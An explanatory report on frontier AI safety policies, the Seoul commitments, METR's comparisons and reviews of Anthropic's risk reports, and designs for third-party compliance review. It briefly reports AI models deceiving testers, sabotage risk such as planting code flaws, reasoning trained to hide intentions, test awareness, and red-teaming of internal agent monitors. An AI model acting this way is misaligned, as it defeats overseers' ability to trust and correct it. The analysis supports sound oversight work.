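# Michael Chen on Strengthening and Externally Reviewing Frontier AI Safety Policies

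## What are frontier AI safety policies, and what has Michael Chen written about them?

A frontier AI safety policy is a published document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. California law uses the term "frontier AI framework". METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, helped originate the idea in 2023 and has advised companies on it since. Michael Chen did some of that advising on METR's policy staff before he moved to a post in California's state government.

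### From threat to halt

Most of these policies center on a conditional promise. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will have a certain protection in place, and if it cannot provide that protection, it will stop. Speaking as METR's policy director in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter described the policies as rules for when a company should increase its security as AI advances.

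METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) works through one example of this promise in some detail, starting with the threat. A person with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, and perhaps cause a pandemic. A future language model might make that expertise much more widely available by guiding would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols.

The company then sets a capability threshold for the threat, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies, reproduces one from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A model reached that threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

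Developers then test whether the model has reached the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Such tests can easily underestimate what a model can do. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may still have the dangerous knowledge, and a skilled user or someone who steals the model might get past the refusals. Several companies therefore promise to test versions that rarely refuse, and to give the model the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have.

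If the model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. In METR's example, it must ensure with very high reliability that no user inside or outside the company can get the model to help with a bioweapon. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's restrictions.

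What a company should halt depends on which safeguard it lacks. If it cannot prevent misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights, the problem is worse, because the model is dangerous just by existing. METR said that such a company should secure the weights as well as it can and develop no further models with such abilities until its security is good enough. A company can promise to halt deployment without promising to halt development.

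METR acknowledged that the science of testing for catastrophic risk was very new in 2023, and it was not sure that anyone could build tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. It also worried that cautious companies would stop while careless ones continued. To limit that danger, it suggested an exception that would let a company continue if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. So even in METR's original design, the halt was conditional, and much of its force depended on the company's candour.

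### Where the idea came from

METR says that it introduced the concept in 2023, when it was still ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. The first policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), took effect on September 19. A week later, METR published its explanation of what such a policy should contain, noting that it had been consulting with several parties. Anthropic limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

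METR's main argument for the approach was that people could accept it even if they disagreed about the danger. Companies would commit to stopping when dangerous abilities appear, which addresses fears of a catastrophe, but could continue development until then, which suits people who think those fears premature. METR acknowledged that the argument depends on accurate tests. It also hoped that companies would gain practical experience that later standards, audits and laws could draw on, and it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient on their own.

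### What companies promised in Seoul

The idea spread from a few companies to much of the industry in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group included the large American developers, Zhipu.ai from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral AI from France. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), companies that had not already published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies.

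AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI governance documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first five, companies commit to assessing the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They will also describe the safeguards meant to keep risk below the thresholds and the process they will follow if a model meets or exceeds them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

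The remaining paragraphs concern accountability. In the sixth, companies promise to adhere to the earlier commitments and to assign roles and resources for this. In the seventh, they promise public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justifies. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments. In the eighth, they promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public help assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

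Under this wording, each company sets its own red lines, which is weaker than an agreement on shared ones. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said on the day of the announcement that international agreement on "red lines" was vital, and she welcomed that many parties had agreed to set some out. The text also calls for input from home governments only "as appropriate", and companies can change their approach later as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

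The other feature is the phrase "if at all", which, read literally, would allow a company to meet the eighth paragraph by explaining that no outsider takes part. The signatories promised much more about what they would document than about who would check it.

### Chen's work and what he has signed

Chen worked on what METR calls evaluations-based AI governance, meaning rules that depend on test results. The profile *Michael Chen* from MATS, an AI safety research programme where he is a mentor, describes him as advising leading developers on how to assess, mitigate and disclose catastrophic risks. He also assisted with outside evaluations, including a review of one developer's report on the risk of sabotage by AI agents, and contributed to a catalogue of incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Michael Chen*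 adds that he gave feedback on emerging rules in the United States and the EU. He is also a part-time doctoral student at Oxford. METR's staff page *Michael Chen* now lists him as former policy staff. He is AI Science Advisor to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services through the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that places technical experts in state government. He advises senior officials on critical safety incidents, AI and cyber defence, and the risks of AI that developers use internally. He probably took up the post after April 2026, the date of a job-board copy of CCST's advertisement *AI Science Advisor to California Governor’s Office of Emergency Services*.

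Chen has published much less about company policies under his own name than his career would suggest. He is a named author of one METR note, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), which summarises Californian and EU rules for readers who work at AI companies and does not argue for changing those rules. METR has since expanded the note to cover laws in New York and Illinois, and the entry in METR's *Notes* lists Garrett Xu as a third author.

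*AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), an AFP report carried by Fortune, quoted Chen on models that deceive their testers. He called it an open question whether more capable models would tend towards honesty or deception, and said that greater access for safety research would help people understand and reduce deception. This is close to an argument for outside scrutiny, but it concerns researchers' access to models, not whether anyone should check that a company follows its own policy.

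Chen states his interest in better policies most clearly in the description of his MATS research stream, where he lists "Frontier safety policies and proposing actionable improvements for companies" among his topics. The other topics are existing regulation, tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities, and ways to make frontier safety practices more likely to be adopted in China. The line about policies does not specify which improvements he had in mind. Before joining METR, he contributed to research on the related subjects of deception by AI systems and hazardous knowledge in language models.

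No signed essay in which Chen makes the full case for stronger and externally reviewed policies has come to light, though one may exist. For now, readers have to reconstruct the case from METR's publications, most of which name no individual author. The citation entry for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), for instance, lists METR as the author. Given his job, Chen very likely contributed to some of this work, but an outsider cannot tell which passages are his or whether he agreed with all the others.

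The publications also differ in how much they recommend. In the 2025 edition of the comparison, METR calls its report "descriptive, not prescriptive" and adds that it does not represent METR's recommendations. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of the documents, links to two example frameworks with a similar disclaimer. METR gives its own advice elsewhere. The 2023 account lists what a good policy should contain. METR's *Updates* lists comments to American agencies between 2023 and 2025, including suggestions on model safeguards and on how to draw out a model's full capabilities. It also lists a June 2025 piece on what companies should share about the risks of their models and, from October 2025 onwards, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which do the kind of checking METR had called for.

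### Specificity, verifiability and outside review

Three demands recur in this material. METR does not group them under these headings; the grouping is an inference from its writing.

A policy is specific if a reader can tell in advance which observation would trigger which action. METR wanted companies to move from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments", and the first question on its 2023 list is which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue. Magic, a developer of coding models, made an unusually specific promise to introduce a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models passed 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Anyone who knows the score can tell whether the tests are due. But a precise number may still be a poor guide to danger, and programming skill is at best indirect evidence about biological weapons risk. Microsoft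 argues that qualitative thresholds allow useful flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. This is a serious argument, but flexibility also lets a company decide after the fact that a model has not crossed the threshold.

A policy is verifiable if there is evidence to show whether the company is following it. METR asked how key stakeholders could verify that a company was carrying out its commitments, "or notice if it isn't". Even a specific policy can be impossible to verify. If a company promises to halt when a model scores 60% on a private examination but never publishes the score, nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept the promise. A note to the Seoul commitments reads, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but leaves open who should be able to do so. Publishing everything could help an attacker by revealing details of security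 measures or dangerous tests, so some of the evidence can only go to people whom the company trusts with confidential material.

In an outside review, which METR calls external scrutiny, qualified people who do not work for a company check its safety claims. A compliance review checks whether the company does what its policy says, while an adequacy review assesses whether the policy, and the way the company carries it out, is enough to control the risk. The eighth Seoul paragraph mentions both questions. A company that set its thresholds far too high could pass a compliance review every year and still release a dangerous model.

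A compliance reviewer needs the policy to contain specific promises, because no one can check whether a company has followed a sentence that would fit almost any conduct. To judge adequacy, a reviewer needs some view of how much risk is acceptable, and METR notes that there is currently no consensus on how to determine that.

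## Did companies keep the Seoul commitments, and how do their policies differ?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The signatories had also promised to include certain content in their policies, but only six of the twelve policies contain every element METR looked for.

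### Who published, and when

METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had still not published a policy in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. METR noted that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI. In a footnote to its March 2025 comparison, however, METR had described the two companies' documents as similar to the other policies.

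Most of the twelve policies appeared around the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025, METR's index had eleven policies and listed NVIDIA as having none, but its comparison from the same month included NVIDIA's. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by independent experts, put the number at twelve or more in November and noted that it had more than doubled that year. Judging by METR's evidence, that growth had ended by the end of March.

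The count has not changed since. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how companies revise these documents, Zhu (2026) still found twelve developers with a policy in September 2026. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, were still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish one. The summit deadline seems to have prompted the companies that were willing to publish, but the rest still had not done so eighteen months later.

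### What the policies contain

METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve policies. All twelve mention some form of accountability. METR's findings on the other eight, as of December 2025, were as follows.

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
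| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing for a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Naver's gap on weight security matters because its other safeguards would do nothing after a theft.

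A company with no capability thresholds may still have good safeguards, but it has not committed to strengthening them at any particular point. If Cohere found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, its policy would not specify whether its existing protections were enough. The signatories also promised in Seoul to set thresholds, so on METR's reading, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA each published a policy without fully keeping the commitment.

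The Seoul commitments cover halting both development and deployment. Amazon, xAI and Naver set conditions only for halting deployment, so they could keep training a model they couldn't secure. Magic and NVIDIA set conditions only for halting development, so they could still release a finished model to customers. Cohere doesn't promise to halt either development or deployment.

Testing for full capabilities is the rarest element, and its absence weakens the others, because a threshold offers no protection if the tests underestimate the model's capabilities. xAI, for example, will deploy a model if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how often the model refuses, which is a reasonable check on what an ordinary user could get from it, but a model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass if it usually declined to share that knowledge.

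Six companies have policies that contain all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count is based on METR's table, but METR does not rank the companies this way.

### Which dangers they cover

Policies with capability thresholds can cover different threats. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Meta and G42 set thresholds for the first two but not for automated AI research. Meta treats it as something that might enhance a model's other abilities, and considers it when testing for those. This is defensible, but a company that does not track automated research separately has no set point at which faster progress would itself require stronger safeguards.

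Google DeepMind's policy covers more risks than most, including harmful manipulation and misalignment, which here means the risk that a model undermines human control. OpenAI's policy had a persuasion category in the version METR compared in March 2025, but not in the one it compared in December. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation, but set no threshold. Cohere's policy is the outlier because it concerns risks to business customers, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. The threats METR lists for it do not include weapons of mass destruction.

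Companies also set different thresholds for the same threat. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon's threshold is a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, with material help beyond other publicly available research or tools. OpenAI's baseline is fixed, but Amazon's changes as new research and tools become public. If rival chatbots count as available tools, each dangerous model that another company releases makes Amazon's threshold harder to reach. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a method for comparing thresholds and attributes their fragmentation to companies setting them ad hoc and with limited justification.

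### A benchmark score and a judgement

Magic's and Microsoft's policies show most clearly how a specific trigger differs from a flexible one. Magic promised to start its dangerous-capability tests once a model reaches 50% on LiveCodeBench. If a new, publicly available Magic model scored 55%, an outsider could give it the same problems and find out that the tests are due, without Magic's help.

Outsiders cannot know the score of a model that Magic has not released, or whether the tests exist until Magic publishes something about them. The score also depends on which problems the tester picks and how many attempts the model gets, so one honest tester could get a score above 50% and another a score below it. Passing 50% leads to tests, not safeguards. Magic calls the capability levels that would require strong safeguards "illustrative", although one of them is fairly concrete. It describes a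 model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold.

Microsoft instead sorts models into four levels of risk, from low to critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model is medium risk if it gives some assistance to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat, and high risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with moderate skills, such as a science education. If a trial found that science graduates completed a fifth more of a laboratory protocol with the model than without it, Microsoft could call that meaningful or not, and an outsider with all the data could not show that it had broken its policy. The outsider could check whether Microsoft had assigned a level and applied the matching safeguards, if Microsoft disclosed both.

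Microsoft defends its levels as flexible enough for a young science. This is a reasonable defense, because a benchmark can become less informative as models improve or its problems leak into training data, and Microsoft's levels at least describe the harm in question. But a company could combine the two approaches. It could use an inexpensive public benchmark to decide when serious testing is due, interpret the results against a described level of harm, and then publish its reasons for the classification.

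The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, calls for measurable risk tiers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far companies already met the code's terms. The subject is close to Chen's work at METR, so he is probably the Michael Chen listed among the paper's eight authors.

### How much a tick is worth

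METR recorded whether each policy contained an element but did not judge the element's quality. For example, xAI gets credit for capability thresholds, and one of its conditions for deployment is that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. This condition is precise and easy to check, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet it. METR says that listing a policy in its index does not mean endorsing its substance, and that it hopes to make policies easier to compare and criticize.

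Even deciding whether a policy includes a given element takes some judgement. Between March and December 2025, METR's count of policies that include halting deployment rose from eight to nine because it added xAI, which had replaced a draft policy with a final one. Its count for halting development rose from seven to eight because it added NVIDIA, and its count for deployment safeguards rose from eleven to twelve because it added Cohere. But Zhu found only one labelled version of NVIDIA's policy and one of Cohere's, so METR probably read the same text differently the second time. An unannounced edit is also possible, because Zhu found developers replacing files without a new version number.

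The most thorough attempt to measure the policies' strength, in Zhu's view, is a December 2025 assessment that scores the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria. Its researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four areas carry equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The researchers read only the policies, not model cards or research papers, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

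The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers judged the weakest area to be risk analysis and evaluation, where a company would state how much risk it accepts and which measurements would show that it had exceeded that level. Ten of the twelve companies scored below 22% in this area. Almost none of the twelve had a process for discovering kinds of risk not yet identified.

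The six policies that contain all of METR's elements scored between 18% and 34%, and no other policy scored above 18%. METR's checklist therefore does separate fuller policies from thinner ones, but a policy can contain every element and still score only 18%. The low scores should be read with some caution, because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice and the researchers did not expect any company to score near the top. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve already had on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve their policies a great deal by copying one another. These scores, too, mostly measure what a policy covers, not how well it would work.

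Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog The Midas Project, gave a harsher verdict in a report card published the day the commitments fell due. Posting on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, he wrote that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. Supporters of the policies had expected companies to compete on safety, or to try out practices that regulators could later adopt. Johnston saw little urgency, and thought the policies differed mainly in how vague they were. The Midas Project's press release (2025) said that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fully met the commitment, including Meta and xAI, which were both in METR's index by March. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Johnston called the report card "one opinionated take" and told readers not to take the grades too seriously.

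Johnston's objections to particular clauses are easier to assess than his grades. Meta promised certain security measures only insofar as they were "commercially practicable". Johnston replied that this amounts to promising to do something if it is in the company's interest. Google wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Google's clause addresses a real problem, because one company's precautions achieve less if its rivals take none, and METR's original design had an exception for such cases. But METR wanted a company to announce when it was using the exception, and readers can't tell from Google's wording when Google would consider itself released.

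Clauses like Google's have since become more important. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. METR's December count of eight companies with conditions for halting development included all four, so it probably overstates what the industry promises today. The institute's seven reviewers graded the four companies' frameworks from B- for Anthropic to C- for Meta, and complained of missing quantitative thresholds and unclear authority over decisions.

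Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that outlook. Mistral, which came last overall, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has yet to publish the policy it promised in Seoul. Because a developer cannot recall its weights after release, it has even more reason to explain how it decides whether to release them.

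Zhu's study offers some evidence, independent of anyone's grades, on whether the policies have become stronger or weaker. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive policy versions and classified 75% of the changes as weakening or removing a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one, and they identified weakenings less often than strengthenings. Some of the weakenings may have been sensible corrections, and the coding rules raise the 75% figure slightly because they count a commitment that moved in both directions as weaker. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only human coder who could check it. Zhu has released the data, so others can test the result.

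## Who should check whether a company follows its policy, and how?

Comparing policy texts can show that a company has weakened a promise, but not whether it keeps its remaining promises. METR treats compliance as a matter of accountability, which it describes as combining internal governance, external scrutiny and transparency.

### What the accountability clauses promise

METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies, but it counted stated intentions, which differ a great deal. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised that a third party would review, roughly once a year, whether the company had followed its procedures. OpenAI promised outside testing "when available and feasible" in version 2 of its policy. Other policies rely on internal sign-off.

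Anthropic's clause is about the company's conduct, and OpenAI's is about the model. Testing a model's knowledge of biology doesn't show whether the company has secured the weights as it promised. OpenAI's wording also lets the company judge what is feasible, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the promise. Internal sign-off at least makes someone responsible for a decision, but that person may also want the release to go ahead.

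These clauses come from the versions METR compared in December 2025, and Anthropic has since revised its policy. It now publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models, and the August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists changes to how the company governs and reviews these reports. The annual review of procedure in version 2.2 is therefore a promise Anthropic made in 2025 and may not be part of its current policy.

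### Keeping a promise that doesn't work

A company can pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review if its policy requires too little. Suppose a company promises to survey its researchers before each release, and to strengthen its security if most of them think the model could replace a junior colleague. It surveys sixteen people, and none of them thinks so. An executive signs the result, and the company releases the model. A compliance reviewer who finds the survey, the answers and the signature would pass the company.

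An adequacy reviewer would ask whether sixteen colleagues would notice a dangerous ability, and whether they would feel free to say so. If the answer to either is no, the company has fully followed its policy but still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. The example is invented, but METR criticised a real survey of sixteen Anthropic employees on similar grounds in 2026.

Compliance is the easier of the two to settle, because reviewers who disagree about how much risk is acceptable can still agree on whether a company ran a test it promised to run.

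### How a compliance review could work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed design for these checks. Michael Chen is the ninth of its fourteen authors, and the paper is the closest he has come to putting his name to an argument for outside review. It covers voluntary reviews of whether a company follows its safety framework, but leaves reviews of the framework's adequacy to other work.

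Few organisations have all the skills a reviewer needs. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of checking whether organisations follow rules and of handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never conducted a compliance review when the paper appeared. The authors also consider consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors, and find gaps in each. They suggest that an accounting firm and an evaluation organisation could work together, though such a team would be harder to set up and could make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

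What the reviewer sees matters as much as who the reviewer is. The authors describe four tiers of evidence:

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, describes how it puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, attending meetings and watching people carry out a process.
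- Technical evidence includes test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

If a policy requires dangerous-capability tests before every release, a chart might show who is responsible for them, and an email might show that someone approved the results. An interview might reveal that the team had two days to do a month's work, and the logs could show whether it tested the same model that customers received. Each further tier gives the reviewer more information but exposes more of the company's secrets.

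The reviewer also has to decide what counts as compliance. Grading each promise as written takes few resources but leaves vague promises open to interpretation. A company can instead translate its promises into controls, concrete measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In the paper's example, a company wants its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, to stay accurate after release. Its five controls include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A third method grades the maturity of each process on a scale from improvised to excellent.

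Controls make the check more consistent, but they give a lot of power to whoever writes them. Under the paper's design, that would be the company or a firm it hires. The company in the example could have all five controls in place while its safety case went out of date, because none of them requires anyone to correct the safety case.

Finally, the company must decide what to publish. Keeping the review secret may encourage staff to speak openly, but gives outsiders no assurance. The nuclear industry compromises by keeping the findings of peer reviews confidential but letting a power plant disclose that a review took place. Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three packages.

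| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Policy as written | A light set of controls | A comprehensive set of controls |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
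| Response to failings | Carry on as planned | Hold back some actions until a few key areas comply | Hold back some actions until the key areas comply |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Once a year | Once a year |

Under the minimalist package, accountants with little knowledge of AI would read charts and minutes, and the company would announce only that the review had taken place. The authors acknowledge that such structural evidence gives limited assurance of compliance. A promise of "third-party review" therefore means little until the company specifies what the reviewer will see and what the public will learn.

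### What reviews could gain and lose

People tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they haven't told their managers. Directors and staff in other departments would also learn from a review whether the company keeps its promises, since they may know little more than the public about how it carries out its policy. Homewood and colleagues also see a benefit for rivals, because some companies judge acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. Evidence that a competitor is keeping its promises could reduce the pressure to cut corners. This may be the strongest argument for publishing results, because many companies have made their pledges to pause depend on what others do.

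The most obvious danger of outside review is a leak. A study the authors cite found 247 security incidents connected to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The authors suggest vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and dividing access among them. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms review their security, so this problem looks manageable. Cost is a larger obstacle for small developers, because part of it is fixed no matter how narrow the review is.

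A reviewer may also wrongly pass a company, which could be worse than no review if it makes people less careful. Auditors have a reason to be lenient with large clients they want to keep, and a further reason if they also sell those clients other services. Employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation or would gain financially from a release. Private interviews and whistleblower protections would reduce the fear of retaliation but not the financial incentive.

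Vague policies are a harder problem because reviewers can't fix them. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The company could not break that promise, whatever it did. The authors recommend naming the conditions that would trigger a consultation and asking reviewers to flag every promise that is too unclear to check. If companies clarified the flagged promises, later reviews would be easier.

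### What METR's reviews have involved

METR's list of published work includes no review of whether a company followed its policy. Since October 2025, METR has instead reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk, which is closer to checking adequacy than compliance.

The first of these arguments concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report as practice for duties its policy might later impose.

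In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR had seen the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and some sample test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on, for instance that the company had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability.

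The checklist led to the review's most useful discovery. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report, a correction that no reader of the published text could have prompted.

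In the same review, METR wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims on good faith, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

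Later reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found more fault with the evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It doubted whether tests of the model's intentions were informative, because the model might recognise that it was being tested. It also objected that the main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a survey of sixteen employees. In the final results, none thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

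METR (2026) went further in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim and had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

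METR also based its agreement in March partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about a model already on the market, but no one has it when deciding whether to release a model. A review that depends on it can correct the record and improve the next report, but it comes too late to stop a dangerous release.

The strongest challenge to Anthropic so far is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who judged from the accompanying investigation and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared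 to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's work comes closest to a compliance review here, because a compliance reviewer would also ask whether a company has reached its own threshold.

METR has also tested safeguards directly. One employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and such tests provide stronger evidence about a safeguard than a company's description of it.

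Chen's MATS profile does not name the developer whose sabotage report he helped review. Two METR reviews fit, from October 2025 and March 2026, and both concern Anthropic. Neither lists its authors, so it is unclear which one he worked on.

### Can a reviewer be independent if the company controls access?

METR has said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its early work on these models consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would influence a release. With GPT-4, it could not train the model further to draw out hidden abilities, and it never saw the final version.

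By October 2025, METR could publish its conclusions, although Anthropic reviewed the text first. METR understood that review as a check for confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. But in March 2026 Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It still had that right in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly light review based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence what a reviewer writes, so Anthropic's record of not interfering is only partly reassuring.

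METR got better terms for an industry-wide pilot earlier that year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did not need the companies' approval, though METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

The largest change came on October 15, 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

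Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

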